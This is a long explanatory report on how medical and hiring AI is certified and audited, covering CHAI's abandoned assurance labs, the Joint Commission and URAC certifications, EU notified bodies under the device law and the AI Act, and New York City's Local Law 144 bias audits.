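Critics also worried about small firms. In December 2024 Miller-Meeks and three other Republicans, Dan Crenshaw, Brett Guthrie and Jay Obernolte, wrote to Tripathi to object to laboratories that charged fees and consisted of "companies that compete", Fox reported in *Republicans want changes from HHS on AI assurance labs*. The venture capital firm a16z also argued that large technology companies would gain control over who could enter the market. In October 2025 Jim O'Neill, then deputy secretary of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS),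 called CHAI a potential "cartel" that could pressure start-ups to join, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Trump administration seeks to sideline healthcare AI coalition*.

Anderson replied that everything CHAI did was voluntary. That is only a partial answer, because a certificate is useful to the extent that hospitals hesitate to buy without it, and if they insist on it, sellers have to get it. Yet small firms also had the most to gain from certification, because a hospital may trust Google's name but needs someone else to vouch for an unknown company's product.

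The last objection was that CHAI was becoming a private regulator. Tazbaz and Tripathi held non-voting seats on its board until July 2024. In January 2025, days before the change of administration, HHS published a plan that cited the *JAMA* article and raised the possibility of new rules to support public-private testing. In *Harnessing AI to make America healthy again*, published in the Washington Examiner, O'Neill and Marty Makary, then head of the FDA, wrote that HHS would not let CHAI or any other private group act as "an implicitly government-backed regulator". They also refused to spend public money on the laboratories.

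CHAI had always described the laboratories as separate from government regulation, and Anderson said that CHAI had engaged with officials at their request. But when two officials help write a proposal and then join the board of the group promoting it, companies can reasonably assume that the government is behind it. The FDA accepts private reviews of some devices and Medicare relies on private accreditors, so the use of private bodies can't be the whole objection. In both cases, however, a government agency can overrule the private body, and no agency would have had that power over CHAI's laboratories.

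### What became of the laboratories

CHAI abandoned the network early in 2025, months before O'Neill and Makary's article, but did not announce the change until June. Anderson told Fierce Healthcare that conversations with hospitals had changed his mind. One of the country's richest hospitals was spending millions of dollars a year to oversee a handful of models and could not afford to oversee more. He concluded that hospitals wanted help monitoring the tools they already had more than help testing new ones before purchase, and he now regards the laboratories as a misstep.

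One service did resemble the original plan. In May 2025 CHAI certified BeeKeeperAI, a company that runs developers' models on patient data from two medical schools, Mount Sinai's in New York and Morehouse in Atlanta. The first data covered chronic heart failure. Developers pay a price that depends on the data, the time and the model's complexity. Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI collaborators open shop to validate algorithms* reported that developers could decide whether to publish their results, although CHAI had promised that results would be public. Mount Sinai was also an investor in BeeKeeperAI.

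When the service opened, no models were being tested or waiting to be tested. BeeKeeperAI's chief executive, Michael Blum, said that many developers were not ready, and that those already selling a product feared another validation "could create waves for them". A company whose product is already selling risks a lot by having it tested again, and even a good result would bring little benefit. All 30 laboratories would have faced this problem unless hospitals had refused to buy untested products or a law had required the tests.

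Becker's counted two certified laboratories by October 2025. By then, CHAI had moved on to certifying companies that sell hospitals software for managing their AI. In February 2026, it told those companies to stop calling themselves certified. The American Heart Association is working with the company Dandelion Health on a smaller laboratory for AI that predicts heart disease and related conditions. Hospitals without research staff still have nowhere to send most other AI products for testing.

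### The Joint Commission's guidance

In June 2025 CHAI partnered with the Joint Commission, a non-profit founded in 1951 that accredits about 70 percent of US hospitals. The partners planned to issue guidance first and a certification later. They would assess how hospitals manage AI, not the AI products themselves.

Joint Commission and CHAI's *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare (RUAIH)*, published in September 2025, has seven elements: governance, patient privacy and transparency, data security, quality monitoring, reporting of safety events, assessment of risk and bias, and training. Much of it is general, and phrases such as "as appropriate" and "when possible" give hospitals a lot of discretion.

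The guidance advises hospitals to ask a vendor, before buying a tool, how it was tested and whether the vendor will validate it on a sample that represents the hospital's own patients. After that, hospitals should check tools that influence treatment more often than those that help with paperwork. They should also report AI-related harm and near misses confidentially to an independent organisation, which can look for patterns and warn others. The partners kept this reporting voluntary to avoid a regulatory burden that might discourage innovation. Voluntary reporting produces incomplete data, since a hospital that fears embarrassment can stay silent.

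### What a hospital must show to be certified

The Joint Commission launched its Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare certification in early June 2026. US hospitals can apply even if another body accredits them. Its standards cover five areas. The examples in this table come from a summary by the lawyer Tonoc Bonilla (2026), Digital Health Insights' *Joint Commission launches responsible AI use certification* (2026) and a Healthcare Dive interview with two Joint Commission executives.

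| Area | What the hospital needs |
|---|---|
| Governance | A written policy for the whole organisation on which tools need oversight and which uses it permits or prohibits |
| Data management | Protection of patient data against theft and unauthorised access |
| Risk and bias | A process for finding and reducing both |
| Monitoring and validation | A list of AI products in use, a record of changes to them, and checks on safety and performance |
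| Transparency and training | Training suited to each job, and information for patients about how AI affects their care |

Reviewers use "tracers", a method the Joint Commission already uses in ordinary hospital inspections, to test whether a hospital follows its own policies. Joel Klein, the chief digital officer of Hackensack Meridian Health in New Jersey, described the process in Digital Health Insights' *Hackensack Meridian earns first Joint Commission AI certification* (2026). The reviewer picked an AI tool from the health system's list and asked for everything connected with it, including the vendor's contract, the evaluation data and the risk assessment. The reviewer then asked staff how they used the tool, or whether they knew it existed. An emergency nurse said that she and her colleagues treated the AI's output as one more piece of information, like a white blood cell count.

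This is a much stronger check than ARCH-AI, in which a radiology site vouches for itself, because an outsider chooses the tool and sees the documents, and a hospital would struggle to coach every nurse. But the reviewer can trace only a few tools. If a hospital has 200 tools and monitors ten badly, a reviewer who traces five at random has about a 23 percent chance of picking at least one of the ten. A reviewer who concentrates on the riskiest tools will have a better chance of finding poor monitoring among them.

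The certification does not validate or certify any AI product, and the Joint Commission leaves hospitals to decide how to meet most of the standards. It considered specifying who should sit on an AI committee but decided against it after feedback from hospitals. William Walders, the commission's chief digital officer, pointed out that in a small hospital the chief operating officer may also repair the boiler. As with ARCH-AI, this flexibility keeps the scheme open to small hospitals but makes the standard less definite. A hospital using the first version of Epic's sepsis model could probably have passed if it had listed the model, trained its nurses and reviewed the alerts. Good monitoring ought to have led the hospital to replace the model eventually, but patients could not have learned from the certificate whether it had.

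The Joint Commission did not announce a price at the launch. For ordinary accreditation, it charges hospitals an annual fee and an inspection fee, based on their services and average number of patients. Hackensack Meridian Health (2026) announced in July that it was the first health system to earn the AI certificate, and no other appears to have announced one by early December. Six months is a short time for such a scheme, but hospitals also lose little by ignoring it, because those that fail or never apply can still use AI and treat Medicare patients as before.

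URAC, a non-profit that accredits organisations such as insurers and pharmacies, started a similar scheme in 2025 that also covers AI developers. *URAC Awards First Health Care Artificial Intelligence Accreditations* (Pennic, 2026) reports that the first three organisations passed in August 2026. They were a specialty pharmacy, a company that helps manage patients' care, and RediMinds, an AI consultancy. The review prompted RediMinds to write formal rules on employees' use of unapproved AI and on what data they may enter into public chatbots. URAC's scheme, like the earlier one, examines how an organisation manages AI, so accreditation is not evidence that a developer's products are accurate.

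### Why most hospitals seek accreditation

Like the AI certificate, ordinary hospital accreditation is voluntary, but it helps hospitals qualify for Medicare payments, a strong financial incentive that the certificate lacks. To be paid by Medicare, a hospital must meet conditions on matters such as nursing, infection control and patients' rights. It can either have a state agency inspect it or pay an approved private accreditor, whose verdict Medicare accepts under deemed status.

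Congress wrote the Joint Commission's role into the law that created Medicare in 1965, so for decades the government could not withdraw it. Medicare had state agencies re-inspect a sample of accredited hospitals. In 2004 the GAO, Congress's audit office, reported on 500 of these checks from 2000 to 2002. State inspectors had found serious deficiencies in 157 hospitals, and the Joint Commission had missed the problems in 123 of them. Most of the missed problems probably existed when the Joint Commission visited, since the two visits were usually no more than about two months apart, though some may have arisen in between.

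In 2008 Congress gave Medicare's administrators more power over the Joint Commission, as the GAO had asked. Since 2010 the Joint Commission has had to apply for approval like its competitors, and Medicare can refuse. The re-inspections matter as much as this power, because without them nobody would have known how much the Joint Commission was missing. None of the AI schemes for hospitals includes similar re-inspections.

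### Whether accreditation improves care

In the largest US comparison of outcomes, published in the *BMJ* in 2018, Lam, Figueroa and colleagues studied 4,400 hospitals, of which 3,337 had private accreditation and 1,063 relied on state inspection. They used Medicare records of more than 4 million patients aged 65 or over, admitted between 2014 and 2017 for one of 15 common medical conditions or six kinds of surgery, and adjusted for differences between patients and between hospitals.

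| | Accredited | State-inspected |
|---|---|---|
| Died within 30 days, medical | 10.2% | 10.6% |
| Died within 30 days, surgical | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| Readmitted within 30 days, medical | 22.4% | 23.2% |
| Readmitted within 30 days, surgical | 15.9% | 15.6% |
| Patients' rating, out of five stars | 3.2 | 3.4 |

Deaths among medical patients differed by 4 in every 1,000 between accredited and state-inspected hospitals, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1 to 8. This difference did not meet the significance threshold the researchers had set in advance. Medical readmissions were clearly lower at accredited hospitals, by 8 in 1,000, while patients were slightly happier at state-inspected ones. Hospitals accredited by the Joint Commission did no better than those accredited by other organizations.

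The hospitals were not randomly assigned to private accreditation or state inspection. State-inspected hospitals tend to be small and rural, and statistical adjustment may not remove every difference between the groups. The study compared two kinds of inspection, so it cannot show what would happen with none. It suggests that replacing a state inspector with a private accreditor does no obvious harm to Medicare patients, but it gives hospitals little reason to believe that paying for accreditation improves results.

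Inspections seem to affect care while they are happening. Barnett, Olenski and Jena (2017) examined the Joint Commission's unannounced visits to 1,984 hospitals from 2008 to 2012. Among Medicare patients admitted during the week of a visit, 7.03 percent died within 30 days, compared with 7.21 percent in the weeks before and after. The most likely explanation is that staff take more care when someone is watching. If so, inspectors see slightly better care than patients usually get, and the same would apply to a reviewer who asks nurses how they use an AI tool.

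A rare randomised trial found that accreditation changed procedures much more than results. Salmon and colleagues (2003) studied 20 public hospitals in South Africa, half of which entered an accreditation programme. Average compliance with the standards rose from 38 to 76 percent in those hospitals and barely changed in the others. Of eight quality measures, only nurses' opinion of the care clearly improved. The trial was small and fairly short, so it could have missed modest benefits.

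Later research is not much more conclusive. Hussein and colleagues (2021) reviewed 76 studies from many countries and found that accreditation was consistently associated with a better safety culture and shorter hospital stays. It was not associated with patient satisfaction or readmissions, and the results for deaths were contradictory. Most of the studies were observational, so the associations may exist because well-run hospitals are more likely to seek accreditation.

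The standards themselves may be part of the problem. Ibrahim and colleagues (2022) checked 20 new Joint Commission requirements against the research the organisation cited for them. The citations fully supported six, partly supported six and did not support eight. The AI standards are newer still, and nobody has yet shown that hospitals that meet them harm fewer patients. One practical test would be to compare how quickly certified and uncertified hospitals notice the next faulty update to a widely used product.

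## Europe's notified bodies

In the European Union, private organisations check medical devices before they go on sale, as the FDA does in the United States. A member state designates each organisation, supervises it and notifies the European Commission of the designation, hence the name "notified body". The manufacturer chooses a notified body and pays its fees. If the device passes, the manufacturer may put the CE mark on it and sell it in every member state.

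The makers of most new medical AI cannot sell it in Europe without a certificate from a notified body, whereas using CHAI's laboratories was voluntary. Notified bodies depend on fees from manufacturers, as the FDA's private reviewers do, but in Europe no government agency makes the final decision.

### How a product gets the CE mark

The maker of a tool that marks X-rays showing a collapsed lung would first define the tool's intended purpose, which determines its risk class. Under the Medical Device Regulation, which the EU adopted in 2017 and has applied since May 2021, software that informs diagnosis or treatment is normally in class IIa or higher. This tool would probably be in class IIb, because a wrong result could lead to serious harm but a radiologist still makes the diagnosis. Makers of most products in class I, the lowest-risk class, assess the products themselves.

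The maker then sets up a quality management system and compiles a technical file with the design, risk analysis and test results. It signs a contract with a notified body competent to assess this kind of software. The maker cannot apply to two bodies at once and must disclose any earlier refusal, which makes it harder to shop around for a lenient body. A notified body may not sell advice to makers whose products it assesses.

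The notified body's assessors audit the company and review the product's file. They can ask for more tests, but mostly they judge the maker's own evidence. For class IIb products, they must examine the file of at least one representative device in each group of similar ones, and they sample others later. A company with several similar X-ray tools could therefore start selling one before any outsider had read its test results. Harrison.ai asked the FDA for a similar arrangement and was refused, although in Europe the notified body, not the maker, chooses which files to examine.

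A certificate lasts up to five years. The maker signs a declaration of conformity and adds the CE mark, followed by the notified body's four-digit number. If the mark has no number, no notified body has checked the maker's declaration.

After the sale, the maker must collect data on the tool's performance and update a safety report every year. It must report serious incidents to the national authority within 15 days, or 10 if a patient has died. The maker gathers most of the data, but the notified body audits the company at least once a year and must approve significant changes to the product. The notified body can suspend or withdraw the certificate, and national authorities can order the product off the market.

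### The PIP breast implants

More than 400,000 women in 68 countries received implants from the French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), according to FDAnews' *French Court Overturns Ruling in Implant Suit* (2015). PIP had approval to use medical-grade silicone but filled many of the implants with a cheaper industrial gel.

PIP's notified body was TÜV Rheinland, a German testing company that PIP hired in 1997 to audit its quality system. TÜV's auditors visited the factory eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced each visit in advance. They reviewed procedures and design documents, which described the approved gel, but never examined an implant or the company's business records. PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, later told police that employees hid the evidence before the auditors arrived.

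The French regulator uncovered the fraud after noticing an unusual number of reports of implants rupturing in patients. In March 2010 its inspectors found the unapproved gel at the factory, and the regulator took the implants off the market that month. In 2013 a French court convicted Mas of fraud.

PIP had become insolvent, so patients sued TÜV. One of them, Elisabeth Schmitt, had received her implants in Germany in 2008 and later had them removed. She claimed €40,000 and argued that TÜV would have discovered the fraud if it had checked PIP's delivery notes and invoices. The German courts asked the EU's highest court what the law had required of TÜV.

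The Court of Justice of the European Union held that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced visits, examine devices or read business records (*The Court of Justice delivers its judgment in the case*, 2017). If it had evidence that a device might not comply, however, it had to take all the steps necessary to meet its obligations. The court also held that notified bodies exist to protect patients, but that when patients could claim damages from them was a matter for national law.

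National courts disagreed for years about whether notified bodies could be liable to patients. Germany's Federal Court of Justice dismissed Schmitt's claim in June 2017, but in another patient's case in 2020 it held that they can be. In France, a court in Toulon found TÜV liable in 2013 whether or not PIP had deceived it, according to National Law Review's *Liability Spotlight now on the Notified Bodies*. An appeal court overturned a French ruling against TÜV in 2015, France's highest court revived the litigation in 2018, and the Paris Court of Appeal found TÜV negligent in 2021.

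### What changed after PIP

*EU Court of Justice Clarifies Product Liability for Notified Bodies* (Mezher, 2017) reports that the case heavily influenced the EU's new device law, the Medical Device Regulation. Several of the regulation's rules correspond closely to what went wrong.

| Weakness in the PIP case | Rule in the 2017 regulation |
|---|---|
| TÜV announced every visit | The notified body makes an unannounced visit at least once every five years |
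| Nobody examined the implants | The body tests samples of the product during unannounced visits |
| Nobody compared purchases with production | For class III devices, the body checks, where appropriate, that the quantities of materials match the number of finished devices |
| Germany alone decided that TÜV was competent | Experts from the Commission and other member states help assess a body before designation |
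| PIP could not compensate patients | Makers must have financial cover for their potential liability |

The regulation also limits how long one lead auditor can deal with the same manufacturer, normally to three years in a row. It did not change who chooses and pays the notified body.

These rules suit factories better than software. An AI company has no raw materials to inspect, and an unannounced visit to its offices would reveal little about how its product performs in hospitals. The closest equivalent to checking PIP's invoices would be to confirm that hospitals are running the version the notified body certified, and to test that version on images the maker has never seen.

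The new law also took effect slowly. Under the old rules, makers could place much of their medical software in class I and certify it themselves. The EU later gave makers more time to comply with the new law, partly because notified bodies could not handle all the applications. The extensions end on 31 December 2027 or 31 December 2028, depending on the risk class, according to the European Commission. Until then, some AI products can stay on sale under their makers' old declarations if the design does not change significantly.

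### What researchers found about CE-marked AI

The clinical evidence behind a CE mark is mostly confidential. Makers have to publish a summary for implants and class III devices, but not for a class IIb X-ray tool. Van Leeuwen, Schalekamp and colleagues in the Netherlands therefore searched medical journals for evidence on radiology AI that already had the mark. In 2020 they found none for 64 of 100 products (*Artificial intelligence in radiology*, 2021).

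The team repeated the search in *Artificial intelligence in radiology* (Antonissen, Tryfonos and colleagues, 2025), using 173 products from 90 companies, all on the market in March 2023. They found at least one paper for 66 percent of them and sorted the products by the strongest kind of evidence available.

| Strongest published evidence | 2020 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64% | 34% |
| Technical performance or accuracy of the software alone | 18% | 35% |
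| Effects on doctors' decisions, patients or costs | 18% | 31% |

Much of the improvement came from older products. Among the 85 products in both surveys, the share with published evidence rose from 39 to 81 percent, so papers often appear years after a product goes on sale. Early buyers had to rely on the CE mark and the maker's claims.

The quality of the research improved less than the quantity. Only 45 percent of the newer papers were independent of the vendor, and 16 percent were prospective, meaning researchers planned the study before collecting the data. Certification files may contain good unpublished studies, so a product with no published paper may still be good. But hospitals cannot tell whether it is, and the CE mark does not help them choose between two certified products. A few products now have much stronger studies. In MASAI, a randomised trial of more than 100,000 women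 in Sweden, screening with AI found 29 percent more breast cancers than ordinary screening.

The number of new products fell as the stricter law came in, from 44 in 2020 to 24 in 2021 and 4 in 2022. Antonissen and colleagues suggest that the new requirements and weaker investor interest both contributed. The figures cannot show whether the law kept out poor products or delayed good ones.

Head-to-head tests are more useful to a buyer than a count of papers. In the Dutch programme Project AIR, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024) tested commercial products on X-rays from seven hospitals. Seven of the products were tested on detecting lung nodules, small spots that may be cancer, on the chest X-rays of 386 patients. A chest radiologist had used CT scans to establish which patients had nodules. Human readers, who looked at 140 of the X-rays, had an average AUC of 0.81. Although all seven products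 were sold with the same CE mark, four did better than the readers, at 0.86 to 0.93, while the researchers found no clear difference between the other three and the readers.

Project AIR also compared two products that estimate a child's bone age from an X-ray of the hand. Both had typical errors of about 0.6 years, close to those of human readers. A German study, *A critical comparative study of the performance of three AI-assisted programs* (Pape, Rosolowski and colleagues, 2024), compared three such products on X-rays of 306 children. The programs performed similarly at the ages when doctors most often order the test and differed more among the youngest and oldest children.

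Independent testers cannot make companies take part. Project AIR tested only nine of the 17 eligible products. Companies with weak products have the most reason to stay away, so the average CE-marked product may be worse than these results suggest. A notified body could insist on such a test, because the maker needs a certificate from that body.

### Who needs a notified body under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 extends this system beyond medical devices and other physical products. It sets requirements for "high-risk" AI on matters such as data quality, accuracy, record-keeping and human oversight. The type of AI system determines whether an outsider checks compliance before sale.

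| AI system | Who assesses it before sale |
|---|---|
| Medical AI in class IIa or above | A notified body, as part of the device assessment |
| Remote face recognition and other high-risk biometric systems | A notified body, unless the maker has fully applied approved standards and chooses to assess itself |
| High-risk AI for hiring, education, credit, infrastructure, migration or the courts | The maker |

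The last row includes many of the systems that people worry about most. A company that sells software to rank job applicants checks its own compliance, signs a declaration and enters the product in an EU database. If it concludes that its product poses no significant risk, it can in some cases avoid the high-risk requirements, though it must document its reasons and register the product. National authorities can investigate later, but no independent body has to examine the software before it is sold.

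Makers of some other products, such as toys, may also be able to avoid a notified body. An amendment of July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, confirms that adding high-risk AI to a product does not by itself make an outside assessment compulsory. A maker can still rely on approved standards instead if the law on the product allows it and the maker also applies standards covering all the AI requirements.

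The Act would considerably strengthen the notified body's check of medical AI. The body would get full access to the training and test data where the assessment requires it. If the body is not satisfied with the maker's tests, it must run suitable tests itself, and as a last resort it can demand access to the trained model. With these powers, a body could test the collapsed-lung tool on X-rays from new hospitals, as Project AIR did, even if the maker objected.

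The amendment also makes the Commission responsible for assessing certain systems before sale, including biometric systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose AI model. The Commission will assign the work to a notified body and can replace one that does the job badly. The company still pays the body directly, but it can no longer choose a lenient one.

### Monitoring after sale

Makers of all high-risk systems, including makers that assess their own systems, must collect and analyse performance data for as long as the system is in use. They must include a written monitoring plan in the technical file. Users must follow the instructions, watch how the system performs and tell the maker about risks. Makers must report serious incidents to the authorities, usually within 15 days. Medical devices already have their own reporting rules, so under the AI Act their makers report only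 breaches of fundamental rights, such as discrimination.

The original Act required the Commission to write a compulsory template for monitoring plans. The amendment replaced it with guidance and a voluntary template, to give makers more flexibility. Plans will probably differ more as a result, and authorities may find it harder to compare products of the same kind. The Act also does not require makers to publish their monitoring results or send them to an independent registry like Assess-AI.

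### The position at the end of 2026

None of the Act's requirements for high-risk systems applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for uses such as hiring and biometrics, and in August 2027 for AI in regulated products. The amendment, which took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed both dates and set several other dates.

| Date | What is due |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2027 | The Commission specifies where product laws already give equal protection, so that makers can skip duplicate AI requirements |
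| 2 September 2027 | The Commission publishes its guidance on monitoring plans |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk requirements start for biometrics, hiring, education, credit and similar uses |
| 28 January 2028 | Deadline for existing product-law notified bodies to apply for designation under the AI Act |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk requirements start for AI in medical devices and other regulated products |

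A company that starts selling its collapsed-lung tool in Europe before August 2028 can keep selling the same model without meeting the AI Act's high-risk requirements until it significantly changes the design. This could give makers a reason to delay improving older products. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed.

One cause of the postponement was the lack of technical standards, which are supposed to turn the Act's general requirements into specific tests and procedures. A maker that follows an approved standard is legally presumed to comply. The European standards organisations missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026. They published the first standard, on quality management, that month and were still developing the rest. Without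 the standards, two notified bodies could reach different conclusions about the same product, and makers of biometric systems cannot use the self-assessment route.

The supply of notified bodies is the other bottleneck. Member states were slow to set up the authorities that designate and supervise them, and the amendment lists this as another reason for the delay. As a stopgap, it lets bodies that already assess medical devices check AI requirements too, if the authorities have confirmed their independence and competence. According to the preamble, however, this power lasts 18 months, so it would end about six months before the requirements apply to devices. Many bodies will need full designation by then, while they are also handling the last products moving to the 2017 device law.

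Raposo's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) argues that the amendment mostly gave Brussels more time and left the underlying burden in place. MedTech Europe, the device makers' trade association, complained that manufacturers must still satisfy two laws at once because the member states had rejected Parliament's proposal to move the AI requirements into device law. Health Action International, which advocates for patients, had opposed that move in *Medical AI at Risk* (2026), warning that medical AI would keep the "high-risk" label but lose most of the obligations that go with it.

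The same dispute has moved to a wider reform of device law, which the Commission proposed in December 2025. The reform would make device law the main framework for medical AI, according to Taylor Wessing's *AI enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* (2026). Trevino's *Everyone Is Only Reading The MDR Half Of Europe's Reform* explains that it would also relax the risk classes of some devices and end the fixed five-year renewal of certificates. Parliament's health committee kept most of the proposal, and Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) reported that the full Parliament would vote in December 2026. The member states must also agree before the reform becomes law.

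A single assessment under one law would spare makers some duplicate paperwork without necessarily harming patients. But notified bodies could lose their new rights to see the data, run their own tests and inspect the model, because those rights come from the AI Act. Legislators could avoid this by copying those rights into device law. If certificates no longer expire after five years, notified bodies will also need better information about how products perform in use. RAPS's *Euro Roundup* reports that a trade group has asked for notified bodies to have access to Eudamed, the EU's database of medical devices, so that they can concentrate on the riskiest products.

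## New York City's audits of hiring tools

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* requires employers that use hiring software to have it audited by an outsider for racial and sex bias. The city has enforced the law since 5 July 2023 and was the first jurisdiction to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. The law puts the duty on employers mainly because the city has little power over vendors based elsewhere. Under the EU's AI Act, by contrast, companies that make hiring software will assess it themselves.

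### What the law requires

The law covers software that uses machine learning, statistics or AI to score, rank, classify or recommend applicants for jobs or promotions in the city. The software must also "substantially assist or replace" human judgement, which the city's rules define narrowly. It meets that definition only if an employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions.

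An employer that combines a résumé score with an interview and a writing test needs an audit if the score counts for 40 percent and the other two for 30 percent each. It doesn't need one if all three count equally and the score cannot override the others, even though the software is the same. Civil-society groups asked the city to drop these criteria because employers could use them to declare themselves exempt. Software vendors and employers' lawyers wanted to keep them, and the city did.

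An auditor is independent if it had no part in developing, selling or using the tool, does not work for the employer or the vendor, and has no significant financial interest in either. The city does not approve auditors or set qualifications for them. A vendor may arrange the audit. Several employers may share one if each has contributed data or is new to the tool.

The audit must be less than a year old. The employer must post a summary on its website with the date, the source of the data, the number of applicants in each group and their results. At least ten business days before using such a tool, the employer must also tell applicants who live in the city that it will do so and which qualifications or characteristics the tool will assess. The notice must explain how to ask for a different selection process, but the employer does not have to offer one.

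The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. The fine is up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for each later one, and each day of use without a valid audit is a separate violation.

### The impact ratio

The audit's main measure is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If a tool advances 30 of 100 women and 40 of 100 men, the ratio for women is 0.30 / 0.40, or 0.75. The auditor calculates ratios for each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two, but may leave out groups that make up less than 2 percent of the data.

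US regulators have long used the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb under which a ratio below 0.8 suggests discrimination. Local Law 144 has no such threshold. The City of New York illustrates its rules with a hypothetical tool that scores applicants for "culture fit", on which Asian women get a ratio of 0.33. An employer with that result could publish it and keep using the tool without breaking Local Law 144, though it might be breaking anti-discrimination laws.

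A ratio can also be low by chance. If a tool treated men and women alike, it could still select 30 of 100 applicants of one sex and 40 of 100 of the other, and a gap at least that large would appear about one time in seven. With 1,000 applicants of each sex, the same percentages would be strong evidence of a real difference. The rules do not require auditors to test whether a gap could be due to chance.

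The ratio does not measure whether the tool predicts who will do the job well. Software that picked applicants at random would be useless but would score close to 1.0. The law also leaves out age and disability. It does not require employers to report how biased their human recruiters are, so an applicant cannot tell whether avoiding the software would help.

For tools that give scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median, but few employers interview half their applicants. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, and 15 of the 20 highest scorers are men. The published ratio would be 1.0. If the employer interviewed only those 20, the ratio of the women's interview rate to the men's would be 5 / 15, or 0.33.

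### How many employers posted audits

For *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) had 155 Cornell University students look for audits and notices as a job seeker would. The researchers compiled a list of employers, mainly from the university's records of where recent graduates had gone to work. They added leading internship providers and employers already known to have posted audits, removed employers far from New York, and randomly selected 391 from the resulting list. In October and November 2023, the students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer. The researchers checked the students' findings and emailed the employers, which turned up two more audits.

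| | Employers | Posted an audit | Posted a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| With open jobs in the city | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Without open jobs in the city | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| Total | 391 | 18 | 13 |

The true share was probably below 5 percent, because the list included employers already known to have posted audits. But the students did not apply for jobs, so they would have missed any notices that employers emailed to applicants.

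An employer that had not published an audit was not necessarily breaking the law. It might not use an automated hiring tool, or might have decided that its tool did not "substantially assist" its decisions. It might also have commissioned an audit and hidden the result, which would be illegal, but an outsider could not tell these cases apart. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that answered their emails, 23 said that the law did not apply to them.

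### What the published audits contain

In the few audits that the students found, only nine of 386 impact ratios were below 0.8. This may be because employers with bad results kept them private. A low ratio could help a rejected applicant sue, so a lawyer might reasonably advise a client to risk the city's fines rather than post the audit. Several auditors said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer took down an audit that had shown ratios below 0.8.

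In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) gathered every audit they could find up to November 2024. Hundreds of hours of searching yielded 116 audits from 31 organisations, and 53 percent of the audits contained at least one ratio below 0.8. Low ratios could still be rare overall. An audit in the city's format can contain 23 ratios, so if only 3 percent of all ratios were low and scattered at random, half of such audits would have at least one.

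Missing data is a more serious problem. In 83 percent of the audits, the employer or vendor did not know the race or sex of some applicants, and in several audits these applicants outnumbered those whose details were known. If a tool selects 40 of 100 Black applicants and 50 percent of the top group, the ratio is 0.80. But if another 50 applicants did not state their race and all were Black, the true selection rate could be anywhere from 40 / 150, if none of them were selected, to 90 / 150, if all were. The ratio could then be anywhere from 0.53 to 1.20. When Gerchick and colleagues made the extreme assumption that all the applicants with missing details belonged to one group, and repeated this for each group, 70 percent of the published ratios could have been below 0.8. The share fell to 28 percent when they assumed that these applicants resembled the others.

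Some audits used no data from real applicants. The rules allow "test data" when an employer has too few records, and 16 percent of the audit reports relied on it. In one case, the scores came from a random-number generator, so the result did not measure the tool. Other reports pooled data from many employers, and readers often could not tell whether any of it came from the employer that posted the audit.

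### The auditors' experience

For *Auditing Work* (2024), Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 17 auditors and other specialists between July 2023 and January 2024. The auditors' main practical problem was getting data. The employer needs the audit, but the vendor often holds the records, and the law does not require the vendor to share them. Vendors cited trade secrets and confidentiality agreements, and one auditor described having to be "kind of aggressive" with them.

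Clients also resisted. Some supplied little data until the first results suggested a problem, then gave full access, apparently hoping more data would improve the figures. One auditor compared clients' reactions to the stages of grief, beginning with claims that they must have sent the wrong file. One client had no record of applicants' sex and assumed an even split because the national population is about half female. The city prohibits auditors from guessing race or sex, but interviewees said some auditors still inferred both from names.

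An auditor who wants to please a client has many ways to do so under the rules. One interviewee said it would be very easy to pick rows of data that gave "stellar results", though the auditors who raised this said they would never do it. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, point out that the rules also let auditors decide how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Nine interviewees said their clients' needs obliged them to treat the four-fifths rule as a target, although the law does not mention it.

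Auditors disagreed about what independence meant. Some sold advice to the companies they audited, which US law restricts for financial auditors, while others thought an auditor should only deliver a verdict. Interviewees also said that some employers had used another in-house department as the "independent" auditor, which the rules forbid. These accounts come from those who agreed to talk, out of 42 people invited, so they are better evidence of what can go wrong than of how often it does.

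### Whether the law did some good anyway

One interviewee compared the law to a first pancake, which always comes out badly but makes the next ones better. Some evidence supports this view. Gerchick and colleagues counted 11 organisations that had carried out audits. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) used the law to develop detailed audit criteria modelled on financial auditing. The audit firm Eticas built software to automate the calculations. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025), Galdon Clavell and González Sendino used that experience to advise other cities and states on the weaknesses of the law's data and metrics.

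Some employers also changed their practices. Auditors told Groves and colleagues that audits had led clients to document their AI systems and discuss them internally for the first time. One employer told Wright and colleagues that it had stopped using the tools for jobs in New York but still used them elsewhere, and Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* reported that others had done the same even without enforcement. Wright and colleagues think the law is most likely to change the industry through this kind of private reconsideration.

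It is reasonably well documented that auditors became more skilled, since the frameworks and audits are public. The evidence that employers improved is much weaker, because it consists of a few employers' statements and the impressions of auditors who sell auditing services. Nobody has measured whether discrimination fell. An employer that drops its software goes back to human judgement, which may be more or less biased than the software.

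### Enforcement and the position in 2026

The city relied on complaints to find violations, but rejected applicants rarely know that software scored them. Wright and colleagues knew of no complaints when they published, and a year later Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action.

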